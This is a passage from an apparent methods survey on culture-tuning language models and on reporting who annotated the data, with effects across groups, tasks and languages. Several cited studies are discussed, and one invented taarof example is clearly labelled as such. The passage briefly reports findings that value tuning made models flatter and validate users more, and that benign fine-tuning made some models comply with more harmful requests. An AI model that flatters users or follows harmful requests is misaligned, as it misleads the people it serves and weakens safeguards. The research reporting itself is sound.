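*BANGLASOCIALBENCH* shows how useful a good description of a small pool of contributors can be. It tests whether language models use Bangla in socially appropriate ways, with 1,719 items on forms of address, kinship and customs. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* (formal), *tumi* (neutral) and *tui* (intimate). Choosing the wrong one can be insulting even when the sentence is grammatical.

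Sijan and colleagues recruited six annotators to write and label the items. All six spoke Bangla at a native level, had always lived in Bangladesh and knew its everyday social life well. Three had undergraduate degrees, two were graduate students with experience in language technology, and one had a college-level degree. Four were Muslim and two were Hindu.

The paper reports religion because kinship terms depend on it. A Muslim speaker typically calls a mother's sister *khala*, while a Hindu speaker calls her *mashi*. Hindus make up about 8% of Bangladesh's population, so six people chosen at random would include no Hindu 61% of the time. Deliberately choosing two Hindus was therefore better than choosing at random. It also suited the test, in which most models mixed up the two communities' terms mainly by using Muslim words in Hindu settings.

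According to this description, the judgments come from educated people. The paper adds that they concern Standard Colloquial Bangla, so they may not suit speakers of regional varieties such as Sylheti or Chittagonian. Many of the published questions also specify an urban setting. "Educated speakers of standard Bangla in Bangladeshi cities" would therefore be a more accurate name for the population than "Bangladeshis". The description doesn't give the annotators' ages, genders or home regions, which is a pity because the right pronoun in this test often depends on age and gender.

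Even a complete description of the annotators would not supply the views of people who were left out. Only two annotators labelled each item, so by the formula a view held by 30% of Bangladeshis would be absent from about half of the items, if the pairs were random. This matters less because the instructions asked for widely shared expectations and annotators could accept a second pronoun, as they did for 157 of the 590 pronoun questions. But the team also revised or removed items that were ambiguous or culturally contentious, and describing the annotators would not recover those disagreements.

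A team with two Hindu annotators may still have items about Hindu families that neither of them checked. One published question is how Pranab Roy, a man with a Hindu name, would address his mother's mother. The options are *thakurma*, *dadi*, *jethi* and *nani*. Bengali Hindus usually say *dida* or *didima*, neither of which is an option, and *thakurma* normally means the father's mother. A record of who labelled each item would help the team find out how this happened.

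Sijan and colleagues suggest that others could use the failures they found to build preference pairs and tune models with DPO. A model tuned this way would inherit the limits of the six annotators.

### A statement of where the result should hold

Psychologists already have a format for naming a target population. Psychology papers used to report experiments on American students as findings about people in general. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality*, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement defining the population to which the authors expect the result to apply, with reasons. The statement also covers the materials, procedure and historical period. An ordinary limitations section lists weaknesses, often vaguely, but this statement commits the authors to a prediction that a replication with people from the stated population can fairly test.

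For a model tuned on the invented taarof preferences, it might read:

> The team built this model for adults living in Iran. The training judgments came from twelve people under 60, recruited in Tehran and Tabriz, who read standard Persian. The team expects the improvement to hold for similar people in other large Iranian cities, because raters from different cities disagreed no more than raters from the same city. It has no evidence about villages. It expects people over 60 to think the model gives in too quickly when someone offers to pay. Five Iranian graduate students in Toronto wrote and graded the test, so the measured gain reflects their standards. All judgments date from 2026 and concern hospitality in written chat. The team does not expect them to carry over to funerals or business negotiations.

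Anyone can check the sentence about people over 60 by showing the model's answers to a few dozen people of that age. If they like the answers, the team was too cautious and can widen its claim. The date matters because customs change. Zhou and colleagues found that 12% of the papers they surveyed named static data as a limitation.

Authors may worry that reviewers will penalise them for naming a narrow population when competing papers claim to represent a whole country. That risk is real, and it is a good reason for conferences to require every paper to name its target population.

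### Describing annotators without exposing them

The details that help readers judge a pool can also identify the people in it. If a paper gives six yes-or-no facts about each of its twelve raters, such as whether they are religious or grew up in a village, there are 64 possible combinations. If all were equally common, about ten of the twelve raters would have a combination that nobody else in the pool shared. This matters mainly when outsiders know who took part. Classmates and colleagues often do, and in a small language community almost everyone might. Someone who recognises a rater from three of the facts then learns the other three.

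Some attributes of raters are dangerous to reveal. Iran persecutes Baha'is, so a published table that marks one rater as Baha'i could seriously harm that person. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A reader would want to know several of these about people who judge social norms.

Coarser categories remove much of the risk. Two yes-or-no facts instead of six give only four combinations, and on average fewer than one of the twelve raters would have a unique one. A team can give a region instead of a town and an age band instead of an age. But coarse categories hide local differences, so it makes sense to keep detail where the claim depends on it. In a test of Bangla kinship terms, for example, the annotator's religion matters more than their exact degree.

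Reporting totals for the whole pool is safer than reporting a row for each person. Sijan and colleagues report four Muslims and two Hindus, and separately three people with undergraduate degrees, so a reader can't tell which degree either Hindu annotator has. But totals still reveal a person's attribute when everyone in the pool shares it. If a paper reports that all twelve raters oppose the government, anyone who can identify a rater learns that person's politics.

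This conflicts with the earlier advice to publish each person's verdicts under a pseudonymous ID. PRISM had enough participants to attach detailed profiles to such IDs, but in a pool of twelve, those profiles could reveal who people are. A small team could publish individual verdicts without background details and report those details only as totals. Readers could then measure disagreement but couldn't compare groups. Researchers who need that comparison could apply for access to the full records under an agreement not to identify anyone.

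Before the work begins, annotators should have a say in how the paper will describe them. The consent form should show them the table or sentence in which they will appear, because "we may publish demographic information" is too vague. It should also let them skip questions without losing pay. Consent is less meaningful when the annotators are students of the person asking for it, so someone else should collect the forms. Some annotators will prefer to be named, as Palm's co-authors were, and a team that anonymizes everyone by default denies them credit.

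When a team withholds a detail, it should write "collected but withheld for privacy" rather than leave the field blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody asked for it.

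## How should gains and losses across groups and tasks be reported?

Tuning a model for one population can also make its answers to everyone else better or worse. A paper that names its target population should therefore also report how the answers changed for other people. A single average can't show this, even if it includes everyone.

### A loss that disappeared in the average

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with World Values Survey respondents on one question, which asks how important God is in your life on a scale from 1 to 10. They divided the respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, which gave 63 profiles with at least ten respondents each. They then gave each model a profile, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked it the question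 100 times.

Their measure of misfit is the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's answers:

$$\hat W_1=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

$F(k)$ is the share of answers at $k$ or below. Suppose half the people answer 6, half answer 10, and the model always answers 5. The people's share and the model's share differ by 1 at $k=5$ and by 0.5 at each of 6, 7, 8 and 9, for a total of 3. Dividing by 9, the largest possible distance on this scale, gives 0.33. A perfect match gives 0. Comparing averages would be much less informative. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, a model that always answers 5 matches their average, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.44.

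Bielik, a Polish model, fitted five American profiles worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned it on 1,180 examples of how people with those profiles answer survey questions on other subjects, leaving out everything about religion. They then asked about God again. Misfit fell for all five profiles, by 16.8% on average. For the other 58 profiles, the average did not change significantly. The results by country, with some averages worked out here from the published figures, look quite different:

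| Profiles | Number | Misfit before | Misfit after | Average percentage change | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, tuned for | 5 | 0.342 | 0.284 | −16.8% | 5 / 0 |
| Other American | 12 | 0.266 | 0.274 | +6.3% | 6 / 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | 0.249 | 0.217 | −10.4% | 20 / 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | 0.173 | 0.250 | +50.2% | 3 / 20 |

The Slovak gains offset part of the Chinese losses, so average misfit over the 58 profiles rose by only 0.019. It still rose slightly over all 63 profiles, which include the five that improved most reliably.

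The percentages need the starting values beside them. Misfit for the average Chinese profile rose by 50.2%, but after tuning Bielik still fitted that profile better than the average American one. The most serious harm was to particular groups. Misfit for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251% to 0.439, which is higher than for any of the five American profiles before tuning. The five worst-fitting profiles were all American before tuning and all Chinese afterwards. A results section should therefore give the level before tuning, the change, and the score of the group that is worst off after tuning.

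Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the pattern to a general push towards higher numbers. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so higher numbers improve the fit for the first two countries and worsen it for China. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens their other conclusion, that Bielik learned something about how Americans of certain profiles think. A model that had only learned to give higher numbers would also fit the five targets better, and the remaining American profiles split evenly between better and worse. They could test this by adding a constant to all of the untuned model's answers and checking whether the fit improves as much as it did with tuning.

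The same procedure failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model tuned on five Chinese profiles. Results got worse for four of those five profiles, while results for the American profiles improved by 13.5% on average. A team therefore can't assume that tuning has helped even the group it was meant for.

These results come from one survey question, three countries and one wording of the prompt. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the question partly because the countries disagree strongly about it, which probably makes the shifts larger than they would be for questions about work, for example. The 50.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of such losses. But gains and losses can cancel in an average for any question, because this follows from arithmetic.

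### Better alignment, fewer different answers

Tuning can also make a model give nearly everyone the same answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries. They then gave the models profiles of other respondents and compared the models' answers to 31 questions with the respondents' own.

For a question with $m$ ordered options, the similarity of two answers $a$ and $b$ is

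$$S(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{m-1}$$

On a four-point scale, an answer one step away from the right one therefore scores 2/3. For unordered options, $S$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the respondents' answers. The diversity score is the average of $1-S$ between the model's answers for people from different countries, so it is 0 if the model gives everybody the same answer. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

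In all six models tuned on all 14 countries, alignment rose, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, and diversity fell. The table gives the range across the models.

| Measure | People | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 50.0% | 38.5% to 41.6% | 47.6% to 57.7% |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.65 |

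Part of this follows from the scoring. It often rewards a model for giving only the majority's answer, as NileChat's test of values does. Suppose 60% of people choose option A, 40% choose option B, and the profiles don't indicate who chooses which. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, but one that reproduces the split is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$).

The team also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would still answer A every time. Hu and Collier found that a person's background usually reveals little about their opinions, so the best guess will often be the same for most profiles. The human diversity score of 37.9 includes individual differences that no profile could predict, which makes it a rather unfair target for a model at this setting. Papers should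 also report the probabilities a model assigns to each option, or a set of sampled answers, to show whether the minority view has disappeared or is just never the top choice.

Good guessing can't explain every result, however. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for every profile. The models lost points by doing so, because an option that more than half of people choose on an ordered scale always has the highest expected score under this measure. This counts against Zhang, Xu and Zhang's suggestion that the models made a cautious choice close to several common answers. The training sample may be responsible, since the team selected it for varied responses and its proportions may have differed from the population's.

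They also propose a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use few independent patterns of internal activity, which researchers call a low-rank bias. They suggest that tuning can therefore alter only a narrow part of the model, where the most common opinions displace the rest. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active units in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the units most active before tuning were still among the most active afterwards. This shows that tuning reorganised the models considerably, but a narrower set of active units could also result from giving everyone the same answer. The paper presents the mechanism as an interpretation of the results, not as a causal test.

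After tuning on all 14 countries, the fit for the least well-fitted Nigerian group improved in three models and got worse in three, although the main text describes a decline across all model families. The fit got worse in all six only when the team left American and Australian answers out of the training data. These results come from multiple-choice questions and supervised training alone, so they don't show whether preference tuning has the same effect.

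The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it can miss a loss of variety within a country. A model could give one answer to all Nigerians and another to all Russians and still get a respectable score. A paper on tuning for a single country needs to report how much the model's answers vary within that country, alongside how much real people's answers vary there.

### Separate models for separate countries

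One way to avoid such conflicts is to keep a separate version of the model for each culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this for ten cultures and tested every version on recognising offensive language in all ten. Their C-DIST measure divides each version's score on its own culture's test by the best score any version achieved on that test, then averages the results. If the Korean version scores 30 on the Korean test and the best score, from the Turkish version, is 40, Korea contributes 0.75. The ideal C-DIST is 1, which means that each culture's own version has the best score on its test.

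A Llama model tuned only on survey answers scored 0.76. Adding short scenarios about social norms raised the score to 0.89, but adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered it to 0.76 again. Under the survey-only method, all ten versions improved the score on the Spanish test, so reporting only the Spanish version's gain there would have overstated the benefit of Spanish-language data. Reporting the full grid of versions and tests takes little space and would prevent this mistake.

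Training one model on several cultures has had mixed results. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that it did not always beat training on one culture, and attributed this to interference between cultures. With CARE, however, native and foreign examples worked better together. A team that combines cultures should therefore report the result for each culture with and without the others' data.

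In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tried to balance a country's preferences against more widely shared ones. A reward model scores answers in place of human raters during some kinds of preference tuning. They started from a general reward model and trained separate versions for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on the PRISM ratings.

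Their method has two steps. The first removes most of the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's rater, because they teach it little about the country. The second gives each remaining pair a weight:

$$W=\min\left(e^{(r_w-r_l)/\beta},\,1\right)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the general model's scores for the answers that the rater preferred and rejected. $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight falls, which is a different role from that of the $\beta$ in DPO. With $\beta$ at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.25 if the general model scores the preferred answer 1.4 points lower than the rejected one, and 0.05 if the difference is 3 points.

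The reasoning is that extreme disagreement often comes from mistakes or bad answers, and one of the most divergent examples in PRISM is a reply about cheesecake that breaks off into computer code. But strong disagreement can also be what makes a culture distinctive. If a general model strongly favors the passenger accepting the Iranian driver's free ride, an Iranian rater's preference for refusing it would get almost no weight.

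For the smaller of two reward models, accuracy at predicting the countries' preferences averaged 58.6% before tuning, 62.1% after ordinary tuning and 63.4% with the new method. For the larger one, the figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and 63.0%, and the best variant of the method left out the first step. The 0.1-point difference between ordinary tuning and the new method is smaller than much of the variation between repeated runs. The South African results show why the untuned score belongs in the table. Ordinary tuning on South African ratings lowered the smaller model's accuracy for South Africans from 64.1% to 61.8%, and the new method brought it back to 64.2%. Compared with ordinary tuning alone, the new method would appear to add 2.4 points, but its score is only 0.1 points above the untuned model's.

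Oh and colleagues also tested the models on only those pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. The new method matched the raters' choices 28.7% of the time, hardly more than ordinary tuning. Using the first step without the weights raised this to 63.0%, but accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%, which is below chance. Oh and colleagues prefer the balanced version and warn that a high score on the disputed pairs may indicate bias. That choice is defensible, but it means that the "country-specific" model mostly makes the same choices as the general model where the general model and the country's raters disagree.

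On a separate set of opinion surveys, the average score rose from 83.0 to 89.7. That average covers only four countries, all among those where the method had done best on PRISM, and Australia's score fell slightly.

The paper also acknowledges that its ratings are all in English, so the results may not carry over to Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel, and that a national average can hide the preferences of minorities within a country. The published results score each country's model only on ratings from that country, so they don't show how well the Chilean model would suit Canadians. A company that offers a single model to everyone would still have to decide whose preferences to prioritize.

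A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model either. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined a reward model whose ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions of them. Its preferences hardly showed up in the language model tuned with it, probably because the tuning data contained few questions of that kind.

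### Other tasks and other languages

Ryan and colleagues mainly studied the ordinary tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Their models are now old and were not tuned for a particular culture, but the study is still a useful example of reporting because it gives results for several groups and tasks at each stage of training.

In one test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before tuning, models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Supervised tuning of one Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3 points for the Americans, 20.3 for the Nigerians and 15.2 for the Indians. The gap between dialects grew from about 1% before tuning to as much as 17.1%, depending on the model. A paper could truthfully describe this as an improvement for everyone or as a new inequality, so it should report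 both the scores and the gap.

Tuning also moved the models' opinions closer to those of Americans relative to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. On reading comprehension, however, Ryan and colleagues found no significant loss in any of nine languages and significant gains in most. On a second test, which required finding answers in a passage, two model families improved in most languages, another got significantly worse in six of the nine, and all lost some accuracy in Bengali. One supposedly English training set was 13.1% non-English, which probably explains many of the gains, but it contained only 71 examples in Bengali.

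Culture tuning itself can reduce a model's general knowledge, but it does not always do so. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Their instruction-tuned Llama model scored 45.4 before any culture tuning. Training on survey answers alone lowered the score to an average of 42.8, while training on survey answers, Wikipedia and scenarios together raised it to 52.6. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a 2024 experiment in which a model trained on principles collected from the public scored within 0.1% of the original model on MMLU.

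A low score doesn't always mean that a model has lost knowledge. After training on the scenarios alone, a Gemma model scored 8.1 on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25. Adilazuarda and colleagues think the model had probably become worse at following instructions. It may well have retained the knowledge to answer many of the questions but failed to answer in the required form. Papers should report the share of unusable answers separately, because a team can often fix a formatting problem with little effort.

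Training on survey answers reduced the Llama model's share of invalid responses on the offensiveness tests from 21.2% to 10.8%, so an apparent cultural improvement may partly reflect the model giving valid answers more often.

### Does culture tuning make a model less safe?

Fine-tuning can change a model's safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless requests and their answers into eight languages and tuned six small models on each version. They then sent the models 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, both in English and in the language used for tuning. Native speakers had checked the translated requests.

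One Gemma model's safety barely changed when it was tuned and tested in English. After tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An English safety test would have missed this, because tuning in languages other than English generally made the model somewhat safer in English. A Llama model became less safe in English whichever language it was tuned in. When tested in the same language it was tuned in, it became less safe in only about half of the languages.

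Scores on a short version of MMLU did not reliably predict any of this, so a stable general score does not show that safety is stable. After tuning, the smallest model refused more harmful requests but also complied with fewer ordinary ones, which suggests that it had simply got worse. Reports should therefore include the model's refusal rate on harmless requests with every safety result.

The data in that study had the same content in every language, so the study tested the effect of language, not culture. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, most culture tuning is meant for people who don't write to the model in English. A team that already has native speakers to judge the model's answers can ask them to check a safety test too.

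Other studies found improvements. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that preference tuning helped models avoid culturally harmful answers, and assesses empathy, sensitivity and helpfulness separately. In *AdaCultureSafe* (2026), a method that ties a model's responses to its cultural knowledge raised a cultural safety score by 12 percentage points. The paper also found that knowledge and safety were only weakly connected. A model may correctly describe a Ghanaian funeral and still make a joke about it, so a good score on customs can't replace a test of respectful behaviour.

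Training for one quality can affect others that nobody intended to change. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tuned models towards 15 values, such as honesty, curiosity and empathy, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. Positive values made the models safer, but all 15 made them more likely to validate and flatter the user. These values were not specific to a particular culture, but a team that trains a model to follow Persian norms of politeness would still do well to check whether it has also started agreeing with users' mistakes.

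### A results table

The table below shows what such a report could look like for the invented taarof model, using invented figures. Each group's score is the share of the model's answers that judges from that group accept. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

| Part | Tested on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups tuned for | Adults under 60 in large Iranian cities | 52% | 74% | +22 (15 to 29) |
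| Groups not tuned for | Iranian villagers | 50% | 58% | +8 (0 to 16) |
| | Iranians over 60 | 55% | 49% | −6 (−14 to 2) |
| | Persian speakers in Afghanistan | 47% | 45% | −2 (−10 to 6) |
| | Americans, in English | 81% | 70% | −11 (−18 to −4) |
| Spread of answers | Pairs of replies that handle the same offer differently (Iranians: 38%) | 30% | 12% | −18 (−24 to −12) |
| General tasks | Knowledge test in Persian | 61% | 60% | −1 (−3 to 1) |
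| | Knowledge test in English | 70% | 70% | 0 (−2 to 2) |
| Safety | Harmful requests followed, in Persian | 9% | 15% | +6 (2 to 10) |
| | Harmful requests followed, in English | 6% | 6% | 0 (−3 to 3) |

An abstract based on the first row alone would report a 22-point gain. The rest of the table suggests that the model now treats most offers the same way, suits Americans less well and follows more harmful requests in Persian.

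The intervals are as important as the scores. The change for Iranians over 60 isn't statistically significant, but its interval extends to a loss of 14 points, so the test was too small to rule out serious harm. Many papers would still describe this result as "no significant loss". The English knowledge test gives much stronger evidence of no loss, because its interval excludes any loss greater than 2 points.

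The intervals should reflect variation from both the choice of judges and chance differences between tuning runs. Three or more runs, with the number of judges per group stated, would give a reasonable idea of both. Since the effect of a dataset also differs between model families, each tuned model needs its own table.

A loss in such a table may be acceptable, depending on how the model will be used. If a hotel in Isfahan uses it only with Iranian guests, the American result hardly matters, and the hotel may even want some loss of fit elsewhere. The result for people over 60 matters a great deal, because they are among the guests. Stating the intended use next to the table lets readers judge which losses matter. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about images, checks both whether a model has acquired the new cultural knowledge and whether its behaviour outside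 the target culture has stayed the same.

No team can test every group, but it should at least test people in the target country whom the annotator pool left out, a group with similar customs, and a group with very different ones. In the Bielik experiment, the Slovak profile served as the similar group and the Chinese profile as the different one, and testing only one would have missed the other's result. The team should choose its groups before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily pick a few that happened to improve.

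## Which claims survive when provenance is missing?

The abstract of a culture-tuning paper usually summarizes its results in a sentence such as "our tuning makes the model aligned with Iranian culture". That sentence makes five claims: a score changed, the tuning data caused the change, the model now fits a population, the fit extends across a range of tasks, and it holds at a certain time. Losing the record of who supplied the data weakens only some of these claims.

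A claim that a model is "aligned" with a culture is hard to support because alignment is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Researchers instead measure a stand-in, such as the share of replies that judges accept. Construct validity is the degree to which the score on the stand-in is evidence about the construct. One way to check it is to see whether scores on several tests of Persian manners agree with one another more than with scores on tests of Japanese manners or instruction following. If tuning raises all of these scores equally, the Persian tests may mostly be measuring something more general than Persian manners.

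A claim therefore shouldn't go beyond what was measured. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Their worked example, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Inferring that a model is "aligned with Iranian culture" because "judges accepted more replies to offers" is surely a bigger leap.

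### Five parts and their records

The table applies this rule to the invented taarof model, whose acceptance rate among people under 60 in large Iranian cities rose from 52% to 74%.

| Part of the claim | Record that supports it | Sentence that remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | Scores before and after tuning on the same items, with intervals, repeated runs and more than one format | "The tuned model scored 74% on this version of the test." |
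| Cause | Who made the training judgments, how the team combined them, and a comparison that changes only the judges | "The score rose after tuning on this dataset." |
| Population | Who wrote and judged the test, how the team found them, and whether they also supplied training data | "These judges accepted more of the replies." |
| Range of tasks | Topics and format of the test items, and what the team left out | "The model improved on these items." |
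| Time | Dates of the training judgments and the test, and versions of the model and files | "The model improved at some time before publication." |

The claims in four of the five rows depend mainly on records about the test. The record of the training data matters most for the claim about cause. Readers also need it to know whose preferences the model learned, which may not be those of the people it now satisfies, since a model could learn taarof from Canadians and still please Iranians.

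*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar division for trials that give only some people access to an AI system. It suggests separate wording for what the measure means, what caused the difference, which settings the result carries over to, and how certain the estimate is. For example, it warns against writing that AI improves something without defining the treatment and the study period. For a tuned model, the treatment is the dataset, so "culture tuning improves politeness" is also too vague.

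Even the measured change can be unreliable when the test is a survey. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. If a model's answers seem to move from American towards Jordanian opinions after tuning, reversing the options might have moved them as far. Khan and colleagues didn't test the effect of tuning, and newer models may be more consistent, but running a survey in two formats before and after tuning takes very little work.

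The same experiments are a reason to keep the range of tasks narrow. When Khan and colleagues extrapolated from only some of the six dimensions in a well-known survey of national cultures, the results were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. A model that matches Iranian expectations about how to treat elders may be quite wrong about how Iranians treat a debt.

Bagheri Nezhad asks researchers to version cultural resources and revalidate them as norms change. Without dates, a paper's results can support claims about what its judges accepted at the time, but not about what Iranians accept now.

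### When foreign examples work as well

It is easy to mistake a gain after training on local data for a gain because the data were local. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models on questions about everyday life in 13 Arab countries, each with one right and two wrong answers. They gave the models twelve examples from one Arab country at a time. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model on them with DITTO, a variant of DPO that needs only a few demonstrations. Then they tried twelve examples from the United States and from each of two Indonesian regions. These are the multiple-choice results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

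| Source of the twelve examples | Accuracy with examples in the prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% |

A team that tried only the Arab examples would have seen a gain of more than 17 points and could easily have attributed it to Arab cultural knowledge. Almheiri and colleagues interpret the result as common sense transferring between cultures.

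The examples may also have taught the models how to answer this kind of question. A Gemma model started at 34.6%, hardly better than guessing among three options, and training on Arab examples raised its accuracy by an average of 22.8 points. When the models had to complete a statement instead, Arab examples in the prompt worked slightly better than American ones (35.8% against 35.0% for Qwen), so local data may matter more for writing an answer than for choosing one. The result also comes from only twelve examples, so it doesn't show that a large local dataset would bring no extra benefit.

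### One abstract in five versions

Suppose that the team behind the taarof model kept every record and also ran the comparison that changes only the judges. Leaving out the intervals for brevity, its abstract could read:

> Preferences from twelve Iranians under 60 in Tehran and Tabriz improved a model's replies to offers and invitations in written Persian. Other Iranians under 60 in large cities accepted 74% of the replies, up from 52%. Preferences about the same answers from people who had never lived in Iran raised the rate only to 61%. All judgments were made in 2026.

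The last comparison supports a claim about cause, since 13 of the 22 points depend on which group judged the training answers.

Now remove the record of the training raters. The team has downloaded the main preferences from a website that describes them only as "Persian".

Training on a public preference dataset whose raters are unknown improved a model's replies to offers and invitations in written Persian. In 2026 tests, Iranians under 60 in large cities judged 74% of the replies acceptable, up from 52%. Training on preferences for the same answers from people who had never lived in Iran raised the rate only to 61%.

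The 13-point difference still shows that the labels mattered. But nobody can attribute it to growing up in Iran, because the unknown raters may have been foreigners using a guidebook. The team also has to drop the word "other", since some of its judges may have rated the training data.

Next, remove the record of the test judges.

Training on a public preference dataset with unknown raters improved a model's replies to offers and invitations in written Persian. In 2026, unidentified judges accepted 74% of the replies, up from 52%. Training instead on preferences for the same answers from people who had never lived in Iran raised the rate only to 61%.

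This weakens the paper more than the previous step did, because the abstract no longer contains any finding about what Iranians accept. It is probably also the more likely loss, because *Who Annotates in NLP?* found less documentation of people who judge models than of people who create datasets.

If the team also can't describe the test items or date the judgments, it has to remove any mention of offers, invitations and the year from its claim. It could keep the comparison with outsiders, but readers wouldn't know what the test covered.

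> A public preference dataset, whose raters are unknown, raised a model's score on an unpublished test of Persian etiquette from 52% to 74%.

Finally, remove the score from before tuning.

> A tuned model scored 74% on an unpublished test of Persian etiquette.

An author could have put "our tuning makes the model aligned with Iranian culture" at the top of any of these five versions.

### Two datasets of anti-LGBTQ+ content

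Researchers who reuse data often have to infer its cultural background from whatever documentation they can find. Wong (2024) did this in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media* for two public datasets, which Wong used to train classifiers that separate anti-LGBTQ+ posts from all others. Tuning a chat model is a different task, but gaps in the documentation cause similar problems.

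The first dataset, LTEDI, contains YouTube comments on Indian videos about LGBTQ+ topics. The second, MLMA, contains tweets that its creators found by searching for slurs and controversial subjects. Wong found no annotator metadata in the form a data statement would provide, and so inferred what was possible from the papers describing the datasets. Wong "tentatively" placed LTEDI in the South Asian cultural sphere and called MLMA culturally undetermined.

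The MLMA classifier did slightly better on test examples from its own dataset, with an F1 score of 0.69 for anti-LGBTQ+ content compared with 0.64 for the LTEDI classifier. F1 combines how much of the content a classifier finds with how often its hits are right. Wong then ran both on posts from 12 countries on X, formerly Twitter. The LTEDI classifier flagged about 50 times as many posts. It flagged a larger share in countries such as India and Ghana than in countries such as Ireland and the United States, and the share rose over time. The MLMA classifier showed the opposite geographical pattern and its rate stayed constant, so whether hatred on the platform appeared to be growing depended on which classifier was used.

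Wong attributes the difference to the training data, because the rest of the procedure was the same. That is reasonable, but the datasets differ in platform, search method, categories and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the annotators' culture as the cause. Some errors look like spelling problems. Wong believes the MLMA classifier confused "Dylan" and "Mike" with a slur containing similar letters. The LTEDI classifier may have flagged some posts for being religious. Wong had no labelled sample of the posts from X and judged the classifiers' suitability by comparing common words. The conclusion that LTEDI suited the purpose better is therefore weaker than the finding that the two classifiers disagreed.

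LTEDI's annotators are better documented than Wong's account suggests. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of their gender, education and language of schooling. Three volunteers from an LGBT society at a university in Galway, Ireland, labelled the English comments. They were a man, a woman and a non-binary person, all with postgraduate education. The team had to explain to them that Tamil speakers use "sissy" politely to mean "sister" and the number 9 as an insult.

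The English part of LTEDI therefore combines South Asian comments with Irish judgments. Wong's reading holds for the comments, but a claim that the classifier learned South Asian standards of what is hateful would not hold.

"Undetermined" is the right word for MLMA. In *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019) requested native speakers with good reputation scores on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and five of them labelled each tweet. The paper doesn't give the annotators' countries, ages or genders. Their agreement on the English tweets was only 0.153 (Krippendorff's alpha), partly because the task had many overlapping labels, so even a complete record of their backgrounds would not have revealed a common standard.

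### Three objections

**A measured score still holds whoever made the training data**, so a missing training record doesn't affect the first row of the table. But readers can't tell from the score what caused it, and they can apply it to a population only if they know who the judges were. Ignoring these limits is the mistake that *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes with deployed AI systems, where people read accurate measurements made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim. The MLMA classifier's 0.69 is a sound result on MLMA's own test, but it is of little use to someone who wants to monitor posts from Ghana.

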